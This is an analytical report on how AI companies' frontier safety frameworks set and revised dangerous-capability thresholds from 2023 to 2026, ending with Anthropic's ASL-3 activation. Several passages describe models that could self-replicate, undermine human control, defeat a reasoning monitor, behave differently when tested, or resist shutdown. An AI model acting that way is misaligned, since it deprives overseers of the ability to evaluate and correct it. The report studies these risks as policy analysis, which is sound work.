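In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework but thought its Critical thresholds seemed too high. In the autonomy category, a model was Critical if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's computers despite the security there, and OpenAI acknowledged that such a model would be very difficult to control. A company that halts development only at that point may be relying on controls that the model can already defeat. OpenAI tried to avoid this by promising to forecast its models' abilities and to have safeguards ready by the time a model reached Critical. It also promised to test more often than Anthropic, whenever effective compute more than doubled,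 but it set no safety buffer.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024 and set seven Critical Capability Levels across four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. To set each level, the company identified the main ways a model could cause harm in that domain, then the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. One of the two biosecurity levels was for a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" in a way that increased their ability to cause severe harm compared with other means.

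Google DeepMind planned to use "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was approaching one of these levels. It aimed to run them every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design the tests so that it was confident a model would set them off while still at least a factor of six away from the critical level.

This left less room than Anthropic's plan. If the dangerous level were 600 units and the alarm were set at 100, a model at 99 could grow to 594 before its next test. The alarm would then go off just below the dangerous level, leaving the company almost no time to examine the result. Google DeepMind would have needed to test more often, or set the alarm at a lower level, to get the same margin as Anthropic.

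The promised response was also looser. Google DeepMind described five grades of security and four grades of protection for deployed models, but did not yet match them to the seven critical levels. It would draw up a plan once a model had triggered a warning. If the right protections weren't ready, it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as writing more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached a critical level without them. The strictest protection for deployed models was meant to give high confidence that nobody could access the dangerous ability, but the company said achieving this was still an open research problem.

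Google DeepMind did not name who would make these decisions. It called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it working by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks appeared. One critic titled a post on the Effective Altruism Forum *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

### How the Seoul summit spread the practice

According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, the company planned to discuss its framework at a summit in Seoul the following week. The British and South Korean governments announced there on 21 May that 16 companies had agreed to publish such frameworks. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, Zhipu.ai in China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United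 Arab Emirates.

Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them. It had to explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. It promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't bring the risk below the thresholds. The frameworks containing these thresholds were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

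The companies could choose which dangers to cover and the level at which each became intolerable. They could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards around the model or how people would use it, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed it. They were supposed to get input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but no outsider had to approve the thresholds.

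In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Beth Barnes of METR welcomed the agreement and said it was vital that countries agree on the "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said in the same announcement that regulation would have to accompany the voluntary promises. Governments at the Seoul summit also agreed to develop proposals on severe risks before the meeting in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*.

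The deadline appears to have at least prompted companies to publish frameworks. A comparison by METR (2025) in March drew on frameworks from Naver, G42, Cohere and the coding company Magic, as well as the four larger developers. Meta published its framework a week before the French summit, though Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* pointed out that this was not entirely voluntary, because the company had committed to it in Seoul. The summit had given the companies a common format for their frameworks, but METR noted that there was still no consensus on what level of risk was acceptable.

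### Meta and the model that makes the difference

Meta had a particular problem in writing such a document, because it released the weights of its leading models for anyone to download. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta called open release essential to American leadership in technology. But as Google DeepMind had observed, people who have the weights may be able to remove any safeguards.

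Meta started from outcomes rather than abilities. It listed three catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and three involving chemical and biological weapons, such as the spread of known weapons to people with low or moderate skill. For each outcome, it described threat scenarios, the essential steps toward it. In one scenario, a small group without much skill learns to carry out complex laboratory procedures reliably.

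A model reached the Critical threshold in Meta (2025) if it "would uniquely enable the execution of at least one of the threat scenarios" and Meta could not reduce the risk. "Uniquely" meant that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached this threshold. A High model gave significant help with a scenario but did not make it possible, and Meta would keep it inside the company unless safeguards lowered the risk. Meta could release a Moderate model, which gave no significant help.

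Meta would first test whether a model had all the abilities a scenario required. If it did, experts would investigate further, sometimes with a controlled trial. Meta set no numerical pass marks because it thought the science was not good enough to provide them. A leadership team would make the final decision on release.

The word "uniquely" makes a model's classification depend on what other companies have already released. Suppose two companies each build a model that would let a small group make a weapon it could not otherwise make. If the first company publishes its model's weights, the second company's model no longer enables anything uniquely, because the group could use the first. Meta's test would therefore be much less likely to stop a developer slightly behind its competitors than one far ahead of them.

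The same applies to the High threshold, though less obviously. In Meta's trials, the comparison group could use existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet. So, as with the staged release of GPT-2, a series of small steps could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold. Anthropic's rule against counting other companies' models was meant to prevent this.

Meta's approach makes sense when attackers can already get an equivalent model elsewhere. As with GPT-2, keeping a model private then protects little, and researchers and businesses lose the benefits. But a competitor's model might have the same dangerous knowledge behind filters that block most attempts to use it. If Meta counted that model as already available to attackers, it could conclude that publishing its own weights would give them nothing new, when it would be giving them the first unfiltered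 version. Meta planned to consider how it would release a model and what tools an attacker might add to it, but it did not explain how it would count models that others kept behind safeguards.

The Center for AI Policy also criticised Meta for covering only misuse by people, not the danger that a model might act against its developers' wishes. Google DeepMind had left that danger for future work too. In the second version of its framework, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", a test a model can meet even if similar models exist.

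### Where the lines came from

Anthropic took the structure of its safety levels from the biosafety levels, but not the thresholds. The highest biosafety levels cover particular organisms that already exist, so scientists can study them and decide which precautions each one needs. Anthropic was setting levels for systems that nobody had built, and compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". It defined only the next level, ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

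The companies identified most of the dangers through threat models, which are accounts of who might cause harm and how. OpenAI reasoned, for example, that carrying out a cyberattack is a scarce skill, so a model that could replace or speed up a professional would increase the number or quality of attacks. This reasoning explains why an ability belongs on the list, but not how much of the ability is too much. The companies relied on the judgement of their staff and advisers to decide that, so they used words such as "significantly", "substantially" and "meaningfully".

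Three of the companies set a threshold for models that could help people without advanced training make a biological weapon, but they defined those people differently. OpenAI meant someone who had taken a university course, Google DeepMind meant a "non-expert", and Meta meant a small group with low or moderate skill. Anthropic did not specify a level of skill. OpenAI would probably have rated a model High if it could help a biology student but nobody less qualified, while Meta's rating would have depended on what other models the student could use.

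The thresholds also depended partly on what evaluators knew how to measure. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defended capability thresholds as a compromise between measuring risk directly and counting computation. Anthropic's policy, for example, had a precise pass mark for self-replication, for which METR's team had already tested Claude, but none for biological weapons, which Anthropic considered more urgent.

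Some of the numbers in the first three frameworks had a published reason, and others had none.

| Number | Purpose | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| One success in ten tries | Passing one of Anthropic's tasks | A model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably improve easily |
| Half the tasks | Setting off Anthropic's alarm | A cautious choice to provide the buffer, with no calculation |
| $1,000 | Anthropic's limit on computing costs per attempt | Roughly the cost of an expert's work for eight hours |
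| 1% of training cost | Further improvement that Anthropic had to allow for | A thief might fine-tune the model, but no reason for the figure |
| Fourfold growth | Anthropic's interval between tests | None for the figure |
| Sixfold buffer | Distance between Anthropic's alarm and danger | It had to be larger than the interval |
| Twofold growth | OpenAI's trigger for new tests | None |
| Sixfold growth | Google DeepMind's interval between tests | None for the figure |
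| Threefold faster progress in algorithms | Google DeepMind's example of a dangerous effect on AI research | None for the figure |

Anthropic's published reasons are sensible, but they mostly concern how to run a test, and none connects a score to an amount of harm. An outsider could check whether Anthropic had tested on time, or whether a model had passed three out of five tasks, but not whether three was the right threshold.

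All four companies expected to revise their frameworks, and two described how a model's results could lead them to do so. If Anthropic decided that a test had flagged a model too early, it had to write new tests and update the policy before it could resume training. If a model made one of Meta's threat scenarios possible, but Meta found that other obstacles still stood in the way of a catastrophe, Meta would add those obstacles to the framework as new scenarios. Meta could then move the model down from Critical to High.

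## October 2024 to 2025: the first round of revisions

Anthropic was the first of the four companies to rewrite its framework substantially. Version 2.0 of its policy took effect on 15 October 2024, a little over a year after the original. Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework in February 2025, and OpenAI published its second in April. Meta's second version came in April 2026, the same month as Google DeepMind's fourth. The revisions all kept the if-then form, but they moved several of the lines and loosened many of the testing rules.

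### Anthropic replaces its pass marks with an argument

The 2023 policy set a passing score for self-replication, and a model that stayed below it needed no new protection for that risk. Version 2.0 reversed the burden of proof by requiring Anthropic to make the case that each model was "sufficiently far" from every threshold, using whatever tests it thought best at the time. The new version also changed most of the numbers that had governed Anthropic's testing.

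| | 2023 policy | Version 2.0 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a model is below a threshold | Results on tests chosen in advance | An argument from all the evidence | Fixed tests may miss new risks, or go off too early |
| Passing the self-replication tests | ASL-3 safeguards | More testing, and faster work on safeguards | Abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3 |
| Time between rounds of testing | Three months, or fourfold growth in effective compute | Six months' worth of improvements made after training, or fourfold growth | The shorter interval left too little time for thorough tests |
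| Safety margin | Sixfold buffer | An informal estimate of what further scaling would do | The science could not support a precise figure |
| Effort spent on elicitation | 1% of training computation | As much as a likely attacker would spend | Fixed methods go out of date |

In the earlier example, a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. Under the 2023 policy, the warning was supposed to come at 100. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could test a model at 200 units, judge it far enough from danger, and not have to test again until 800. The informal estimate of further scaling is meant to prevent a model from passing 600 units before its next test, so the margin now depends on how accurate that estimate is. The old buffer had also depended on a prediction of where danger began.

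Losing the pass mark affected outsiders more than Anthropic, because they could have checked a model's results against it. Two careful people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold. Anthropic tried to make up for this with new procedures. It began writing a Capability Report on what each model could do and a Safeguards Report on the protections, and it promised to seek internal criticism and comments from outside experts on both.

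Reversing the burden of proof probably made Anthropic more cautious about weapons, for which the old policy had no pass mark. Seven months later, Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 under this rule.

Version 2.0 also relaxed some safeguards. Anthropic dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers, because it thought none of those models had reached a harmful level. For ASL-3, it replaced lists of required measures with descriptions of what the measures had to achieve. Products open to the public still had to withstand intensive attacks by expert testers, but access controls and monitoring were enough for Anthropic's own staff and sufficiently trusted customers.

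In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It withdrew that promise in version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 31 March 2025. Less than two months later it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, so it must have been well into developing the model when it withdrew the promise. Under the promise, the evaluations for ASL-4 would have been due at about that time.

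Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is fair, because a model may be expert in biology and mediocre at AI research, and a single level for both would be misleading. The promise also no longer made much sense once Anthropic had stopped fixing its tests in advance. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But under the original promise, the company had to think about the next danger before it had a model that might pose it, whereas now it can wait until the upgrade. Anthropic did add one higher threshold in version 2.1, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

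### Self-replication loses its place

In their first frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each included self-replication among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. All three removed it between October 2024 and April 2025.

Their reasons differed. Anthropic said it had chosen its original threshold partly to have some line in place while it learned more about the threats, and it now believed that line was too low. Google DeepMind dropped its Autonomy category in February 2025 because a new section on deceptive AI covered most of the danger. It also judged that misuse of an autonomous model would not add enough risk to require special controls on the model's release. OpenAI thought the threat models for self-replication were "not yet sufficiently mature", so it moved the ability into a new group called Research Categories, which it would study without setting thresholds.

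These explanations are compatible, but they point to different remedies. If the line was too low, a company could have drawn a higher one. Anthropic instead kept the old level as a checkpoint that prompted more testing, and added a threshold for AI research, which it thought might speed up progress too much for its evaluations to keep up. If nobody understood the danger well enough, as OpenAI believed, more research was the right response, but there would be no agreed line if models became able to self-replicate before the research was done. OpenAI lists turning self-replication back into a category with thresholds as its response in that case.

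Google DeepMind went furthest in replacing what it had removed. The second version of its framework set two levels of "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to work out how to achieve its goals. At the first level, a model understands its own situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that the company "cannot rule out" that it could seriously undermine human control. For this level, the company proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second level, the monitor no longer works, and the company had no remedy.

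In September 2025 Google DeepMind described the whole approach, including these levels, as "illustrative only" and attached no conditions for release. In April 2026 it made the first level a working threshold, requiring periodic assessments of any model that reached it, and dropped the second. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, called the threshold's definition "notably vague". The reviewer could not tell which evaluations would decide whether a model met it, and thought this was arguably the most important of the new thresholds to get right.

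Meta had no threshold of this kind in its first framework. Its second, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added a category called Loss of Control, with two outcomes to prevent. One is that Meta can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, for instance because the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The other is that Meta can no longer monitor a model in use. So the companies still worried about models escaping control, but they now asked whether a developer could still see what its model was doing rather than whether the model could survive on its own.

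### What OpenAI's High came to mean

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company could release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or lower. Version 2, published on 15 April 2025, removed the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in how it ran the process in practice. A model rated High now keeps that rating regardless of its safeguards, but OpenAI may release it if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

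This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because the old rule also let safeguards lower a dangerous model's score. The change was in how OpenAI judged the safeguards. It had planned to repeat the capability tests with the safeguards turned on, but now called that plan "flawed". One likely problem is that a model trained to refuse will fail a test of weapons knowledge even if a simple jailbreak would extract that knowledge.

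OpenAI now asks for an argument that people can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that everyone with access can be trusted. It sets a measure of success for each safeguard and compiles the results in a Safeguards Report. This is a better way to test a filter, but the old standard, "Medium or lower", was at least a level on a published scale. OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain once it has "sufficiently" minimised it.

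OpenAI also redrew its weapons thresholds, with some consequences that are easy to miss.

| What a model can do | Level in 2023 | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat | High | High |
| Help anyone at all create a known threat | Critical | High |
| Enable an expert to develop a new threat | High | None, unless the threat is highly dangerous |
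| Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Critical | Critical |
| Help with nuclear or radiological weapons | Same scale as biological weapons | No threshold |

OpenAI published a list of 12 key changes with the new version. One was moving nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories, which OpenAI justified by saying that building a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge and scarce materials. OpenAI didn't single out the two changes in the middle rows, although both raise the threshold. In 2023, OpenAI would have halted development of a model that could help anyone make a known weapon, unless safeguards lowered the model's score. In 2025, it could keep developing such a model under tighter security and would need safeguards against misuse only before releasing it.

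The change follows from OpenAI's new definitions, under which High means a significant increase in an existing kind of risk and Critical means a new kind of risk "with no ready precedent". Since terrorists have already used known biological and chemical weapons, a model that helps more people make them counts only as High. The definitions sort dangers by how new they are rather than by how many people they might kill. A model that could help a million untrained people instead of ten thousand biology graduates would be much more dangerous, but it would pose the same kind of risk.

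OpenAI also dropped its rule of testing again whenever effective compute more than doubled. It now tests each new release that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and tests during development only if its forecasts suggest that a model might be dangerous before release. This suits a period in which companies improve models without much extra training. The drawback is that a model used only inside the company may get less scrutiny, though OpenAI promises to test internal agents that substantially advance the frontier.

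OpenAI also stopped promising to test versions fine-tuned for misuse. The 2025 text mentions fine-tuning only as an example of how to test a model whose weights the company plans to publish. A thief could also fine-tune a stolen model, so the narrower test relies on OpenAI keeping its weights secure.

### When a competitor goes first

The new framework also covers releases by other developers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, says that if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". This does not commit OpenAI to dropping its safeguards as soon as a rival does.

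The framework is narrower than the announcement in some ways. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has such a system. It may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The framework is broader than the announcement in that it applies even if a competitor has only developed the system, not released it, and it covers Critical abilities as well as High ones.

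Two of these conditions would be fairly easy to meet in the situation the clause was written for. If a rival published a model that helps novices make weapons, with no filters at all, even a weak filter on OpenAI's model would be more protective. OpenAI could also argue that its model adds little to the overall risk, because attackers would use the rival's. The duty to tell the public is harder to evade, since everyone would know whether OpenAI had made an announcement.

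OpenAI also takes competitors into account in its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Its Safety Advisory Group considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. That part of the framework does not separately require OpenAI to tell the public how much the comparison mattered.

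Google DeepMind had already made a similar but less conditional reservation in February 2025, writing that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It argued that some precautions do society little good unless everyone takes them. If five companies have a model that can design weapons and one fails to secure it, a thief can steal that company's model however well the other four protect theirs.

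Google DeepMind removed that sentence in September but added other companies' models to the things it would consider before a release. It reasoned that its own model would probably add little risk if similar models were already public with few protections. As with Meta's first framework, this makes a threshold less restrictive for a company that is slightly behind its competitors.

Meta itself moved the other way. In its first framework, Meta counted an outcome as new only if people could not bring it about with "existing tools and resources", which could include other companies' AI. In the second, Meta compares against what people could do without general-purpose AI. Because every model is now measured from the same starting point, small improvements can no longer add up to a large one unnoticed. Anthropic had refused since 2023 to excuse its own models by pointing to competitors' models,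 but in its 2026 policy rewrite it too made its plans depend partly on other developers.

### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, one of its four original categories, saying its risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would deal with those risks through its rules against political campaigning and lobbying, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for laws on labelling AI-generated content.

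Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for a similar ability. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that it covered models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in important situations, leading to severe harm. The company called the threshold exploratory and expected that it might revise it substantially.

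OpenAI tracks only harms that are immediate or irreversible. Google DeepMind also thought that harm from manipulation would come relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, but it treated this as a reason for lighter security rather than for having no threshold. OpenAI's approach keeps its framework focused on sudden disasters, but usage rules apply to customers and do not cover how persuasive a model has become. OpenAI therefore no longer promises to hold back a model that reaches a certain level of persuasive ability.

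Google DeepMind's threshold would be hard to apply, however, because the company has not said which situations count as important or how large a change in belief would be substantial. For *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Axios asked what Google was doing to limit the danger. A representative replied that the company was tracking the ability and had developed new evaluations, including studies with human participants. The reply described how Google measures manipulation, but not what it would do about a model that scored high.

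### Google DeepMind's levels move from abilities to harms

Google DeepMind revised its thresholds more often than OpenAI or Meta. Apart from those for AI research, they changed as follows.

| | May 2024 (1.0) | February 2025 (2.0) | September 2025 (3.0) | April 2026 (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Helping non-experts with known biological threats; helping experts with new ones | Substantially increasing a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties | Helping low- to medium-resourced actors enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The same, plus a lower level for significant harm |
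| Cyberattacks | Automating attacks on poorly defended targets; helping amateurs with severe ones | Drastically cutting the cost of the former; cutting the cost of severe ones tenfold | Helping with severe attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The same |
| Human control | Acquiring resources and running copies of itself | Two levels of instrumental reasoning | The same, as illustrations only | One lower level, with required assessments |
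| Manipulation | None | None | One exploratory level | The same |
| When to test | Every sixfold growth in effective compute and three months of fine-tuning | "Regularly" | For a new model's first release, and after material improvements | The same, with an exception for small, low-risk releases |
| If safeguards are not ready | Would pause, or take other steps such as better tests | The plan "may involve" a pause | No explicit pause, but no release without an approved safety case | The same |

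The early thresholds described what a model could do, while the later ones describe what would happen as a result. In February 2025, for example, Google DeepMind set a cyber threshold at a reduction in cost "of an order of magnitude or more" compared with the AI tools of 2024. A model that cut the cost of a serious attack from $1 million to about $100,000 would reach that threshold. Evaluators would know what to measure, though measuring it would be difficult.

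Under the September version, a model instead crosses the line if it gives enough help to add expected harm at severe scale. This is close to a risk threshold, because the answer depends on the attackers and their victims as well as on the model. But Google DeepMind put no number on the harm or its likelihood, so the new test lacks both the measurability of a capability threshold and the clarity of a numerical limit on risk. Flynn and colleagues said the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most needed strict treatment. The new definitions may well identify those threats better, but outsiders would find them harder to check.

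The weakening of Google DeepMind's pause is partly a matter of wording. Even in 2024, the company had allowed itself alternatives to stopping. Since September 2025, its policy has allowed further development of a model that has reached a misuse threshold only if the company considers the security around the model's weights adequate, which implies a pause if it does not. The 2025 text introduced its conditions for accepting a risk with "if, for example", and in April 2026 Google DeepMind deleted "for example", so the conditions now read as requirements. They still leave the company a lot of discretion, since it may decide that its security is adequate because other developers do no better.

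Other changes made the framework stricter. In the second version, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each threshold, which it had not done in the first, using a scale from RAND, a research institute. In 2026 it raised the level for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to what it calls 2+, which adds protection against dishonest employees and well-funded criminal groups.

The April 2026 version also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical ones and cover harm that would be "significant" but not "severe". The GovAI reviewer welcomed them because they require the company to act before a danger becomes extreme. For weapons, however, the two levels differ only in whether the harm is called "significant" or "severe", and the reviewer pointed out that Google DeepMind doesn't explain the distinction. The reviewer also found the new governance section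 lacking in detail, because it doesn't specify who makes which decision, who can block a release, or how internal disagreements are handled.

### Meta's new labels

Meta's second framework appears more permissive than its first. In 2025, the heading for a Critical model was "Stop development", and the heading for a High model was "Do not release". In 2026, these became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations".

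The rule for High models is much the same as before. Meta had already planned to reduce such a model's risk to Moderate, after which it could release the model. The rule for Critical models changed more. Meta used to promise to pause development and investigate as soon as a model appeared to make an attack possible. Now it can continue development once it has finished its risk assessment and put tested safeguards in place.

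More models will probably reach Meta's High and Critical levels under the new definitions. A model is now High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to an attack, and Critical if continuing to develop it could do so. Meta also kept the old "uniquely enable" test for Critical, for models whose risk it can't reduce. It extended that test to new catastrophic risks that it can't yet estimate or put a limit on, so not knowing how large a danger is can now be a reason to stop development.

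Meta's first framework left the final decision to a "leadership team", while the second gives it to the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta also promised to publish a safety report for each frontier release, whether or not it published the weights. The new rules are harder to meet when the weights are published, because Meta has to reduce a High model's risk to Moderate before any release, and people who download the weights may be able to remove the safeguards it relies on.

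Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and said that the company's protections had to keep up with its models. That description fits the framework's wider scope and its fixed comparison with a world without AI, but not its removal of the automatic pause.

### The later adopters

More companies had published frameworks by then, including xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them and finds that most describe dangerous levels of capability. The policies differ more in what happens once a model reaches those levels. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of them, including Microsoft's and NVIDIA's, but not in those of xAI, Amazon, Cohere or Naver.

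xAI is also missing from METR's list of the nine developers that say how often they will test their models, and from its list of the seven that commit to drawing out a model's full capability. These omissions matter as much as where a company draws its line. If a developer tests rarely or half-heartedly, a model can cross even a very cautious threshold without anyone noticing.

### How close the models were

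As its models approach a threshold, a company learns more about that threshold and may discover that it drew the line in the wrong place. It also has more to gain from moving the line. We can't tell from the timing of a change which reason was behind it, but a change made when models are close to the threshold calls for more evidence.

As far as anyone could tell, Anthropic's models were some distance from the weapons threshold when it made its 2024 changes. Anthropic said that none of the models under its ASL-2 safeguards had reached a harmful level. It didn't include test scores in its list of changes, so readers of that list could not see whether a model had been about to pass the self-replication tests when Anthropic demoted those tests. In the same month, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, which makes the distance harder to judge.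 Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise about ASL-4 is more awkward, because it came so soon before the release that would have tested the promise. Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard a week before that release.

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. The threshold its models were about to reach, for helping someone with basic training make a known weapon, stayed roughly the same. OpenAI raised the weapons thresholds for helping experts and people with no training. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI changed the framework to avoid an imminent High rating in biology, though it did change what a High rating would require just before it expected to give one.

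Google DeepMind's frameworks contain no test results, so they can't settle the question for any of its three revisions. In 2024, the company expected its first framework to be working "well before these risks materialize", and by February 2025 it was using the framework to evaluate Gemini 2.0.

Meta announced its new thresholds together with its assessment of a new model, Muse Spark. According to the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta had used the new framework in deciding to deploy the model. The company said that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose a risk of loss of control, and that the model's safeguards were strong in every category it had measured. These conclusions may be right, but the public had no chance to question the thresholds before Meta applied them.

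## 2025: the biological weapons threshold is reached

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called this the first real test of the company's policy. Within three months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also added protections against biological misuse to new models. All three companies called these protections a precaution, and none announced that a model had crossed its threshold.

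At the time, Anthropic called its threshold CBRN-3. Like today's CB-1 line, it applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, but it covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. Anthropic's policy was to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold if the company could not show that the model was far enough below it.

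### What the tests found

The threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the evidence was mostly about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by government institutes in Britain and the United States. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but gave the company only high-level results. Anthropic published these tests and marks for biology.

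| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in which people plan how to acquire a weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times adds significant risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Three days of questioning by Deloitte's biosecurity specialists | No fixed mark | Substantially more risk at some steps | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |
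| First long virology task | Below 0.5 clears the model; above 0.8 counts against it | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | The same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
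| Four sets of questions on laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Three of the four | Close to human level |

On most of these tests, a low score was good evidence that the model lacked the ability, but a high score meant only that Anthropic needed to investigate further. Opus 4 passed the upper mark on one virology task, yet it did slightly worse on the weapons questions than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18. Anthropic thought that human grading made the results on the weapons questions unreliable. The questions with images were no longer very informative, because Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts.

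The planning trial most closely resembled the feared misuse, but each group had only 8 to 10 people. Each group's average score had a margin of 13 points either way. At the extremes of both margins, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3, so the reported 2.53 was a rough estimate.

The trial also couldn't have produced the fivefold uplift that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that meant a gain of 80 percentage points, the trial couldn't have reached it either. The trial could therefore show at most that a model was probably safe, and it didn't show that for Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

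Anthropic did rule out the capability for the cheaper Sonnet 4, which it released the same day without the new safeguards. That decision took some judgement, because both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation, and the people in the planning trial had used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned more tests but didn't expect them to change its conclusion.

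Outsiders could dispute these numbers, but Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, found that only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind. In June, Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025) had raised the more basic question of whether such tests reveal much about an amateur's chances of making a weapon.

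### A precaution that the policy required

Anthropic had already decided to use the new safeguards when it got these results. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company made the decision after launching Sonnet 3.7, which had improved on some weapons-related tasks. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected the first version to have faults. The tests then gave it more reason for concern, because some outside testers reported that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested".

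Anthropic's own policy required ASL-3 safeguards once the tests had failed to clear Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 protections* presented the decision as erring on the side of caution, and said that the company might remove the safeguards if further study cleared the model. Anthropic was cautious mainly in adopting that requirement and preparing for it.

The careful wording also left it unclear which of Anthropic's other promises now applied. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, reported that in March the company had withdrawn its promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added that its current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4, though Lovely noted that it lacked the detailed warning tests originally promised. If the promise had still been in force, Anthropic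 could have argued that it did not apply to a model that only might have crossed the ASL-3 threshold.

### What ASL-3 meant in practice

The new safeguards had to stop people from misusing the model and from stealing it. Anthropic relied mainly on its classifiers to prevent misuse. It wrote rules that sorted requests into forbidden uses, acceptable uses that were still relevant to weapons, and clearly harmless ones. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them.

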